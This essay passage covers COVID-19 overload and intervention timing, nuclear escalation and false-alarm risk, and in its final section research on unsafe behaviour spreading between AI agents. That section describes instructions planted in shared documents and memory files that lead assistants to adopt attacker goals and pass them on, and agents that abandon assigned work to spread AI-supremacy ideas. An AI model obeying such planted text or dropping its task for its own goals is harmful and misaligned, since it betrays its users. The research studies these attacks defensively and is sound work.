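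Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, studied 8,516 COVID-19 patients at 88 American veterans' hospitals. They adjusted for factors including age, severity of illness and month of diagnosis. Intensive care patients treated when their hospital was near its peak number of COVID-19 patients died at 1.94 times the rate of those treated when it had few. When COVID-19 patients outnumbered the unit's original beds, the ratio was 2.35. This group had only 35 intensive care patients, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.25 to 4.39. Deaths did not clearly increase while COVID-19 patients filled less than 75% of the original beds, which is consistent with a system that copes up to a limit.

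European estimates are lower. In *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland*, survival was steady until intensive care units were 70% full, then fell from 81% to 78% as occupancy rose to 80%. This amounted to about 137 excess deaths, or 4.8% of all deaths when occupancy was above 70%. In Austria during the pandemic years, patients in units over capacity died at 1.18 times the rate of those in units 76% to 100% full, according to *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes in critically unwell patients*.

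It is less clear whether overload also killed people with other conditions. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Alberta and Ontario, Canada* found that surges raised the odds of death by 80% for COVID-19 patients but did not change them significantly for patients with any of five other conditions. However, *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality After Major Surgery Among US Adults* found that deaths after major surgery rose more in hospitals with very many COVID-19 patients than in those with few, with an odds ratio of 1.38. The difference was in urgent and emergency operations, not in planned ones. Neither comparison includes people who stayed away from hospital.

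French, Hulse and colleagues (2021) give a much larger estimate in *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Their model associates 75% occupancy of intensive care beds across the United States with 12,000 excess deaths two weeks later, and occupancy above 100% with 80,000. Most of this difference may not be due to overload, because beds fill up when many people are severely ill, and many of those people would die even in an uncrowded hospital. French and colleagues describe occupancy as a marker of wider problems rather than a direct cause of the deaths.

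The measured effects of overload are therefore small compared with the effect of contagion. Overload may double the death rate among the most seriously ill, while unchecked growth at the pace of early 2020 multiplies infections by ten in two weeks. These studies cannot show what would happen to a hospital system with several times as many patients as beds, because lockdowns and changes in behaviour ended most surges before that point.

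### COVID-19's toll and the cost of a week

Official counts missed many deaths from COVID-19, so researchers compare deaths from all causes with the number expected without the pandemic. In 2022, WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million. Countries reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years. In 2024, the Global Burden of Disease study estimated 15.9 million excess deaths for the same period. Both estimates leave out deaths after 2021 and rely on modelling for the many countries without complete death records.

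With a doubling time of 4.2 days, infections multiply by 3.2 in a week. If a government imposes the same measures a week earlier, and infections then decline at the same rate, every later day of that wave has 68% fewer infections. Deaths in that wave fall by the same proportion, or slightly more if hospitals avoid overload.

Detailed models estimate somewhat smaller reductions in deaths. In a 2020 preprint, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 American deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025) that a lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48%. A 48% reduction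 is consistent with infections doubling about every seven days rather than every four. This slower growth is plausible for that week because many people had already begun to avoid each other.

These figures all assume that the public would have followed the same rules equally well with fewer deaths in the news. They also cover only the first wave. A smaller first wave leaves more people susceptible to the second, so some of the deaths it avoids may only be delayed. But vaccination began in Britain in December 2020, so many people who escaped infection in the spring could have been vaccinated before they were next exposed to the virus.

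### The warning of January 2020

*Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) appeared three days after the Wuhan travel ban and urged governments to restrict movement while the properties of the virus were still unknown. WHO declared an international emergency four days later and first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Norman and colleagues doubted that China's travel restrictions would contain the virus. They warned that people without symptoms might spread it, which would make temperature checks at ports unreliable, and that mass infection would overwhelm contact tracing. These concerns proved correct in most of the world. Their central argument, that waiting for better data would be harmful, also proved correct, given how much a single week mattered in March.

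Some of their statistical claims were weaker. They argued that superspreading causes researchers to underestimate *R*, because the average of a small sample from a fat-tailed distribution is usually too low. This is true when researchers count how many people each patient infected and take the mean. But Chinazzi and colleagues, for example, inferred *R* from the number of cases exported from China, which does not require such a count.

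Norman and colleagues also expected early death rates to be too low, since deaths lag behind diagnoses. They did not mention that undetected mild cases make the rates too high. In early March 2020, the WHO reported that 3.4% of confirmed patients had died, but later estimates for that year mostly found that fewer than 1% of all infected people died. Their statement that practically all the uncertainty made the problem worse was therefore too strong.

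Norman and colleagues called a temporary reduction in connectivity "the only approach that is robust against misestimations" of a pathogen's properties. They asked for fewer contacts within communities as well as less travel between countries. In early 2020, reducing contacts within communities slowed the virus, while travel limits alone delayed it by days or weeks. That evidence is against their claim only if connectivity means just travel between countries.

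Their most alarming claim was that growing travel had brought humanity "close to a transition to conditions in which extinction becomes certain". Humanity's survival of one pandemic cannot refute this, but the claim still needs support, and for that they cite *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system* (Rauch and Bar-Yam, 2006).

Rauch and Bar-Yam simulated a grid in which each site is empty or holds either healthy or infected hosts. Healthy hosts spread into neighbouring empty sites. The pathogen spreads to neighbouring hosts, and infected sites eventually become empty. Each new infection may be slightly more or less contagious than the one it came from. When all spread is local, a highly contagious strain kills the hosts around it and dies out with them, while less contagious strains survive elsewhere. Long-distance links let a highly contagious strain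 reach new hosts before it has killed all those nearby. Above a critical share of such links, highly contagious strains take over everywhere, the host population collapses, and the pathogen dies out too.

The transition is sharp, so a population could approach it without much warning. Where it falls depends heavily on the assumptions. Rewiring one link in 10,000 to a random site is enough to cross it when hosts reproduce slowly and the pathogen kills quickly, but when hosts reproduce fast and the pathogen is slower, the system survives any number of long-distance links. Humans reproduce slowly compared with the speed of an epidemic, which puts them nearer the vulnerable end. But people recover from most infections and gain some immunity, while infected hosts in the model never do either. People also change their behaviour when a disease is killing their neighbours.

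No one has fitted this model to a human disease, so we cannot use it to estimate how near the transition is. Even past the transition, the pathogen usually dies out and its hosts suffer severe losses, but the hosts only sometimes die out too. Rauch and Bar-Yam concluded only that growing travel might expose people to large pandemics without much warning, not that extinction is certain.

Travel can also spread immunity. The Daily Beast's *Stuck on a Plane Beside a Sick Person* describes a 2019 study in which the epidemiologist Robin Thompson and colleagues modelled a mild strain of a disease followed by a more dangerous one. In the model, frequent travel made a major epidemic of the dangerous strain less likely if infection with the mild strain gave strong protection against it, because more people had already caught the mild one. If the protection was weak, travel only helped the dangerous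 strain spread faster.

The immunity threshold shows why the strength of protection matters. Suppose the mild strain has infected 70% of people and the dangerous one has an *R* of 2.5. If past infection halves the chance of catching the dangerous strain, *R* falls to about 1.6, which still allows a large epidemic. If it cuts the chance by 90%, *R* falls to about 0.9 and the dangerous strain dies out.

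The two models reach opposite conclusions about travel partly because Rauch and Bar-Yam leave out immunity, whereas Thompson and colleagues fix in advance how dangerous each strain is. Thompson's mechanism is most plausible for diseases such as influenza, whose strains have circulated among people for generations. *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments of infectious disease outbreak risk* notes that people are less likely to have such partial immunity to newly emerged pathogens. COVID-19 was caused by such a pathogen, and in early 2020 frequent travel mostly brought it to more countries sooner.

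## Nuclear escalation as a multiplying harm

When nuclear powers fight, each attack can provoke a larger one, so a clash that kills a few hundred people could lead to a war that kills hundreds of millions. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes two ways for a nuclear war to begin. A government may knowingly launch the first nuclear attack because a crisis or conventional war has grown until it sees no better choice. Or it may mistake a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launch what it believes is retaliation.

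### Crises that climb step by step

A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would lead to the destruction of the country that made it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a government can still make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by taking steps that raise the risk of a war neither side wants or fully controls. He later compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. A climber who can't credibly threaten to jump can still frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where anyone might slip.

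A nuclear crisis favours the side more willing to run risks, and the risks accumulate. If each move carries a 2% chance of losing control, a crisis with twenty moves has a 33% chance of ending in disaster.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts that Baum and colleagues cite, the submarine's captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to permit a launch. According to other accounts, Arkhipov calmed the captain down, but the submarine never came close to firing. In either case, a few exhausted men on the submarine could decide whether to fire, which neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had intended.

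The strategist Herman Kahn was more optimistic about control. *On Escalation* (1965) arranges conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a political crisis to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. More than half of the rungs lie above the point where nuclear use begins in earnest, and Kahn thought leaders could pause or climb down from most of them. The ladder helps them do so only if both sides place the same act on the same rung. One side's generals may regard an attack on a submarine base as part of a conventional war, while the other side's generals regard it as the start of a nuclear war.

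### An illustrative ladder

Suppose that a border clash between two nuclear powers kills 1,000 people, and that at each stage the conflict has a 20% chance of escalating to the next, where thirty times as many people die. With these invented numbers, each stage adds six times as many expected deaths as the one before, because the death toll rises thirtyfold while the probability of reaching that stage falls only fivefold.

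| Where the conflict stops | Deaths | Chance | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border clash | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Short conventional war | 30,000 | 16% | 4,800 |
| Major conventional war | 900,000 | 3.2% | 28,800 |
| Limited nuclear war | 27 million | 0.64% | 172,800 |
| Full nuclear exchange | 810 million | 0.16% | 1,296,000 |

The expected toll is about 1.5 million deaths, although four clashes in five end with 1,000. The full exchange happens once in 625 clashes and accounts for 86% of the expected deaths. Each step makes the outcome five times less likely and thirty times deadlier, so expected deaths rise sixfold. (The last step raises them 7.5 times, because a full exchange has no higher rung to climb to.)

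If *p* is the chance of continuing and *g* is the factor by which harm grows at each step, the rarest and largest outcomes dominate when

$$p \times g > 1$$

On a ladder without a top, the tolls would follow the power law that comes from growth with a random stopping time, with the exponent

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\ln g}$$

Here α is 0.47. The mean is infinite when α is below 1, which happens exactly when *pg* is above 1. A real escalation ladder has a top, because one more thirtyfold step would push the death toll above the world's population.

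Small changes in *p*, the chance of continuing, greatly affect the expected toll because they apply at every step. Lowering *p* from 20% to 10% reduces the expected toll from 1.5 million to 117,000. At 3%, *pg* is just below 1, the expected toll is about 4,000, and the five outcomes contribute roughly equally to it.

As with *R* early in an outbreak, uncertainty about *p* raises the expected harm, because the same leaders, weapons and war plans influence every step. If *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance of a full exchange is 0.41%, compared with 0.16% if *p* is known to be 20%.

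A set of 100 such clashes has an 85% chance of including no full exchange and a 45% chance of including no nuclear war at all. Without a nuclear war, the average toll of those clashes would probably be around 35,000, about one-fortieth of the true expected value.

The weakest assumption is that *p* stays the same from rung to rung. The first nuclear explosion might horrify both governments into stopping, but it might also destroy the communications they would need to do so.

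### What couples the steps

The time available for a decision is one of the strongest influences on whether a warning leads to war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, define it as the time leaders have before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated response. They assume that in calm periods both the United States and Russia wait for both satellites and radar to indicate an attack, but that in a crisis a warning from either would be enough.

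The table uses the most likely decision times for a crisis from the *Appendix and Supplement* to their paper. The last column is based on two of their other assumptions, that operators take about 3.5 minutes on average to explain a false alarm and that these times are exponentially distributed.

| Apparent attack | Decision time | Chance that a false alarm is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, aimed at the United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
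| Land-based missiles, aimed at Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles, aimed at the United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Submarine missiles, aimed at Russia | practically none | nearly 100% |

Both countries could loosen this coupling by keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give each side more time to decide whether to launch. In the model, doing this credibly lowers the median yearly chance of a war from a false alarm from 0.9% to 0.3%. The extra time is valuable because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, a ballistic missile cannot be recalled once fired.

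Tension can also make a false alarm more convincing to officers. Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD, the North American warning centre, gave satellites, radar and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that warnings from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already suggests that an attack is likely, so one faulty sensor could supply the second warning. Even a sensor that stopped working could count as a warning, because officers feared sabotage.

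Conventional attacks can unintentionally threaten nuclear forces. The political scientist Barry Posen examined how this might have happened in a naval war between NATO and the Soviet Union. NATO ships hunting submarines in the Norwegian and Barents Seas could have endangered the Soviet nuclear forces based on the Kola Peninsula, and Soviet leaders might have been tempted to use those forces before losing them. For similar reasons, Anthony Barrett's 2016 paper for RAND advised the United States to make its own forces less threatening to Russia's ability to retaliate. Baum (2020), summarizing that advice, adds that the United States should try to reduce the chance that Russia activates Dead Hand, a system built to allow retaliation even if an attack has killed the country's leaders.

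Alliances can pull in countries that had no part in the original dispute. NATO's members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, which deters attackers but could also turn a local clash into a war between several nuclear powers. Looser ties can have the same effect. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the Soviet Union sent a flotilla to keep the US Seventh Fleet from intervening. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, reports claimed that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorized the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons, possibly to make the United States come to Israel's aid. According to later testimony, the defence minister proposed a nuclear demonstration and Meir rejected it.

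### Four false alarms

In the American system, operators hold a first conference to investigate a warning from one sensor. If a second kind of sensor confirms the warning, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. They call a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president, only if confidence is high. From 1977 to 1983 they held 999 conferences of the first kind, six Threat Assessment Conferences and no Missile Attack Conferences.

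In November 1979, a technician at NORAD mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a live computer, and the displays showed a large Soviet strike. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. Bomber crews prepared for take-off before staff confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing.

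On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the glare of rocket engines.

In January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin before the rocket's course showed that it was no threat.

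Barrett and colleagues describe a 1995 incident involving Russia as the only case they know of in which warning data led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched nuclear weapons in that incident, but the known facts support a weaker claim, because considering a response is several steps short of ordering one.

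These incidents had different causes, so no single fix would have prevented all four. Better training might have prevented the first and better equipment the second. In 1983 a natural event triggered a false alarm in the warning system, and in 1995 a message did not reach its intended recipients.

### Estimating the yearly chance

In 2008, the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the risk of full-scale nuclear war by multiplying the frequency of events that could start a crisis by the chance of each later step. He counted three events in about fifty years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, or 0.06 a year. Only the Cuban Missile Crisis itself reached that level, which gives a one-in-three chance for that step. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale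 war. The resulting risk is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or between 2% and 39% over a century.

The first two factors are estimated from very little historical data, and the last two are guesses. Baum and colleagues argue that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two as well, since there might have been one such event or five if history had gone slightly differently.

Barrett and colleagues studied false alarms with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster. If false alarms of type *i* occur at a rate $x_i$ a year, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that condition *j* holds, such as a leader deciding to launch, then the yearly rate of war is

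$$x = \sum_i x_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range.

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| First-stage alarms | 43 to 255 a year in each country |
| Alarms that a second sensor confirms | 0 or 2 a year |
| Chance of launch if a false alarm reaches leaders in calm times | 33% on average |
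| Chance of launch if a false alarm reaches leaders in a crisis | anything from 0 to 100%, 50% on average |

The mean estimate is a 2% chance per year that one country launches nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. The median is 0.9%, and the 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The two launch probabilities are the weakest inputs. If leaders have declined to launch in *n* cases, the method assigns an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2) to a launch in the next. This gives one in three when the 1995 case is the only one, and one in two for a crisis, where there are no cases. Yeltsin's decision not to launch is little evidence that a third of leaders would have launched, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at producing ranges than best estimates. Oddly, halving the number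 of false alarms under this method reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because fewer harmless alarms also mean less evidence that operators can recognize a false alarm.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too high or too low. The alarm data are from 1977 to 1983, and NORAD has not published such figures since the mid-1980s. The model treats Russian systems as equivalent to American ones and most of its inputs as independent. It also leaves out many ways in which a war could start, which would make the true risk higher than the estimate. The historical record is only a loose check, because a constant 2% yearly chance would still have left a 47% chance of no such war in the 37 years from 1975 that Barrett and colleagues consider.

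Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of such an exchange, from all causes, at about 0.38% a year. At a constant rate, that would be a 32% chance over a century, compared with 87% for a yearly chance of 2%. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* observes that such assessments rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

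In 2018, Baum and colleagues declined to add another number. Their model has 14 scenarios. Six begin with a crisis or a conventional war that escalates, either on purpose or inadvertently. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack, and the other four with a false alarm. The total rate is

$$\lambda = \lambda_T P_T + \lambda_F P_F$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the rate of threatening events, $\lambda_F$ is the rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack is under way, and each *P* is the chance that one of them leads to a nuclear strike. High tension can raise all four quantities at once. If it triples each of them, the risk rises ninefold, so an average over calm and tense years says little about the danger in a particular month.

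They also compiled 60 historical incidents, but counting them does not establish how likely nuclear war is either. The list covers the United States better than more secretive countries, and historians disagree about how close many of the incidents came to war. Lewis and others found in 2014 that several came very close, while Bruno Tertrais concluded in 2017 that none had since the Second World War.

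### Safeguards, deterrence and restraint

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots hurried to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

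Sagan's other examples include the bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 while carrying four hydrogen bombs. One of its tasks was to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a broken connection from an attack. If the bomber had hit the radar station, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, a flight meant to help prevent false alarms would have produced the signs of an attack.

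Kenneth Waltz, Sagan's opponent in a long debate, replied that deterrence makes nuclear war extremely unlikely because leaders know how much damage retaliation would do. Every nuclear crisis so far has ended without a nuclear strike. Petrov, Meir and perhaps Arkhipov chose restraint even when other people favored escalation or a machine reported an attack. This is evidence that *p* decreases near the top of the ladder, and a model that assigns even odds to a launch leaves most of it out.

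The evidence is also thin on the higher rungs of escalation, where it matters most. We know a fair amount about the lower rungs from dozens of crises, but only one false alarm is known to have led a leader to consider launching, and no war has yet tested whether two nuclear powers can stop after the first nuclear explosion. Sagan's examples show that safeguards can fail in combination, but not how often. They are stronger evidence against Waltz's confidence that the risk is close to zero than for any particular estimate.

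Deterrence also links the two numbers in the ladder, because fear of a larger *g* lowers *p*. If nuclear weapons make a war between great powers ten times as deadly, they save lives on average only by making such a war less than a tenth as likely. The long peace since 1945 is consistent with a reduction of that size, but it is too short to demonstrate one.

Governments face a similar trade-off when they decide how quickly their missiles should be ready to fire. High alert makes a surprise attack less attractive, but leaves less time to recognize a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues modelled a proposal by the analyst Pavel Podvig for each country to secretly take its forces off alert part of the time, so that an attacker would never know when to strike. With both countries off alert half the time, the estimated risk of war from a false alarm roughly halved.

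### From fire to famine

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how the harm can continue to multiply after the last explosion. Nuclear explosions start fires, which can emit many times more material than the mushroom clouds contain. Smoke in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay there for years, spreading around the world and blocking sunlight. The surface then cools, and scientists in the 1980s called the extreme form of this cooling nuclear winter. Rainfall also changes and crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. Supply chains, finance and communications can then spread the damage further.

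Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In their largest case, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, a week-long war with 4,400 weapons puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It kills 360 million people directly and more than 5 billion through starvation, or about 14 famine deaths for each direct death. In the smallest case, with 5 million tonnes of soot, 255 million people starve within two years. Thirty times as much soot causes only about twenty times as many famine deaths, partly because the size of the world's population limits how many people can starve.

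These figures assume that international trade stops, and that food goes to as many people as it can keep alive while the rest receive none. They measure the size of the shortage, and a real famine could turn out better or worse.

The main dispute is about the soot. *Extinction of the human species*, a review, contrasts Xia's results with a 2018 study by Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. Reisner worked at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have usually doubted it.

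Ross attributes much of this division to the interests of the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms. Those interests may explain why the dispute has lasted, but they cannot be used to determine how high the smoke would rise. Ross also acknowledges that the uncertainties are real. Both camps mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, so they disagree mainly about how much cities would burn and how much of the smoke would reach the stratosphere.

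The National Academies did not side with either camp or run their own models, and fallout was outside their remit. They were least certain about how the fires would behave and how people would respond, and they noted that uncertainty accumulates from step to step. If five steps are each independently uncertain by a factor of two, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of almost five. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's, because it assumes countries would hold back about half their weapons. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

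Even a sceptic has reason to take the famine seriously. If there is only a 10% chance that a war of the largest size would starve 5 billion people, the expected number of famine deaths is 500 million, more than the 360 million killed directly. Road crashes, an additive harm, kill about 1.25 million people a year. A war that killed 360 million would match that toll on average if it had a 0.35% chance of happening each year. If famine killed another 5 billion, a 0.02% chance would be enough. *Extinction of the human species* describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, so even this outcome may fall short of ruin in the strictest sense.

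### Where the likeness to disease fails

An average such as *R* can describe an epidemic because an epidemic consists of thousands or millions of infections that nobody chooses. A nuclear war would depend on a handful of decisions by a few people, which is too few to average, and one person's judgement can determine the outcome, as Petrov's might have done. Nobody can measure *p* from early cases and use it to predict the next step, as epidemiologists do with *R*.

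The few people who can escalate a nuclear crisis can also stop it. Two leaders can end a crisis with a telephone call if they trust each other enough, whereas a government has to change the behaviour of millions to end an outbreak. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for this purpose. Researchers have begun to test in war games whether AI models would show similar restraint.

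Leaders can skip stages of nuclear escalation. A false alarm could lead from peace to a full nuclear exchange in less than an hour, whereas an epidemic has to pass through every smaller size on its way to a million cases, which usually takes weeks. The nuclear case might therefore include no smaller disaster to serve as a warning.

Governments can also limit how far a nuclear war could escalate by reducing their arsenals in advance. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia had offered to keep observing its main limits, and the United States declined.

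On 19 November, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from a group that campaigns for disarmament, calls the planned dialogue useful but far from sufficient. The three countries have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and no negotiations on a new treaty are under way.

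## Unsafe behaviour that spreads between AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps. Agents increasingly read messages and files that other agents have written, and unsafe behaviour can spread this way. One agent writes a harmful instruction or a bad plan in a message or shared file, and a second agent acts on it and repeats it in something a third will read. Many agents also keep notes in a memory file, because they otherwise forget everything between sessions. An instruction saved there can affect an agent's later work on unrelated tasks.

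In 2024, *Agent Smith* demonstrated in simulations that unsafe behaviour can spread between AI agents. A manipulated image in one agent's memory spread through a population as agents interacted in pairs, and it made them ignore their safety training (Wu, Ying and colleagues, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

For a population of similar agents, Wu and colleagues define *R* as the number of others that take in material from an affected agent before it recovers or someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour. For agents that share files, it helps to split this further:

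$$R = n \times w \times a$$

Here *n* is the number of unaffected agents that read an affected agent's files, *w* is the chance that a file carries the instruction, and *a* is the chance that a reader adopts it. If *n* is 4, *w* is 50% and *a* is 80%, then *R* is 1.6. Halving any one of the three lowers *R* to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

### Assistants that share documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) measured these factors for personal assistants that cannot contact one another. Each person in the simulation has an assistant with a private memory and asks it to read, write and edit ordinary documents, some of which go to other people. The researchers planted an instruction in one document that gave a goal and asked the assistant to remember it and pass it on. The goals ranged from preferring a soft drink to repeatedly running an attacker's software.

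In 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, the goal reached 38% of assistants on average when they all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% when they all ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants usually adopted the goal once they read a document that carried it, but only 18% to 55%, depending on the model, of the documents that unaffected assistants read carried it.

Models also differed in how often they passed the goal on. After adopting it, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in about 85% of the documents they wrote, and Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates gives Luna roughly a 29% chance of adopting the goal after one reading and passing it on, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly an 85% chance. An affected Luna assistant would therefore need more than three unaffected readers on average to bring *R* above 1, and a DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistant only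 slightly more than one.

The researchers then simulated three groups of 30 people, with three planted documents in each. The adoption rates in the table come from the smaller groups, and the other figures come from the larger ones.

| Model | Adoption after reading | *R*, assistants affected by step 15 | *R*, steps 16–30 | Assistants affected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
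| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

Each early value of *R* is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. A single Kimi assistant affected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early *R* would be 1.4. The table is therefore weak evidence that the goal spreads faster between Kimi assistants than between other assistants.

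Unsafe behaviour spread unevenly, as SARS and COVID-19 did. Of all affected assistants, 53% affected no others, but chance alone would put that figure at 41% or more. The top 20% caused 69% of the spread, which is better evidence of superspreading. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their simulation. Luna was an exception, since none of its assistants affected more than three others.

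Documents also outlasted the work that produced them. In one DeepSeek simulation, a single document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 steps and led to 22 of the 30 cases. When an assistant ignored an instruction, the instruction stayed in the document, so the next reader could still adopt it.

### Why growth was roughly linear

The number of affected assistants rose steadily, by about one every two steps, although one would expect exponential growth with *R* above 1. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to the limited rate at which assistants came across affected documents. *R* also fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. With only 30 assistants, exponential growth could not have lasted long in any case. If three are affected at first and each generation is 1.66 times as large as the last (the average early *R*), the total reaches 30 after three more generations.

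The researchers had fixed in advance who would read which document and when, and most affected assistants adopted the goal at or soon after their first task. The steady rise is therefore probably due in part to how quickly the researchers scheduled those first tasks. The goal could spread faster in a larger population with more frequent exchanges.

The researchers also designed the large groups so that outbreaks would not trivially die out or reach everyone. The values of *R* are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but not for predicting what would happen in a real office.

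The main results also depend on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the instruction whenever an assistant shortened or garbled it. In a test of one model without this service, a planted document affected 21% of assistants. The instruction reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. It mostly failed to spread because affected assistants left it out of what they wrote.

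Dangerous goals spread less often than the usual mixture of goals, most of which were harmless preferences or false beliefs. With Luna, dangerous goals reached a fourth assistant in a chain in 8% of runs, compared with 24% for the usual mixture. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they did so in 39% of runs, compared with 76%.

### Ideas that spread in conversation

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would persuade one another directly. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged a few messages and then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had saved in files. If an idea has probability *p* of spreading at each meeting, it can keep spreading when an affected agent meets more than 1/*p* others.

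Most affected agents saved the idea in the file that defines their identity and goals, which they reread at the start of every session. These agents passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would push *R* above 1. Agents that saved it in other files passed it on in only 17% of meetings and would need about six each.

More capable models were often more resistant, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the instructions in this experiment, even harmless ones, whereas GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. (Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two were in its fellowship programme.)

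In a separate test with teams of six coding agents, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Advocacy of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among GPT-5.4 or Claude agents. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their assigned work and wrote programs to spread the idea.

Ideas often changed as they spread. After several meetings, a message promoting American dominance became a note about the computer system the agents were running on. Some altered messages spread as effectively as the originals, so an attacker may release a message that keeps spreading but no longer serves the attacker's purpose. Instructions to copy the text word for word reduced these changes.

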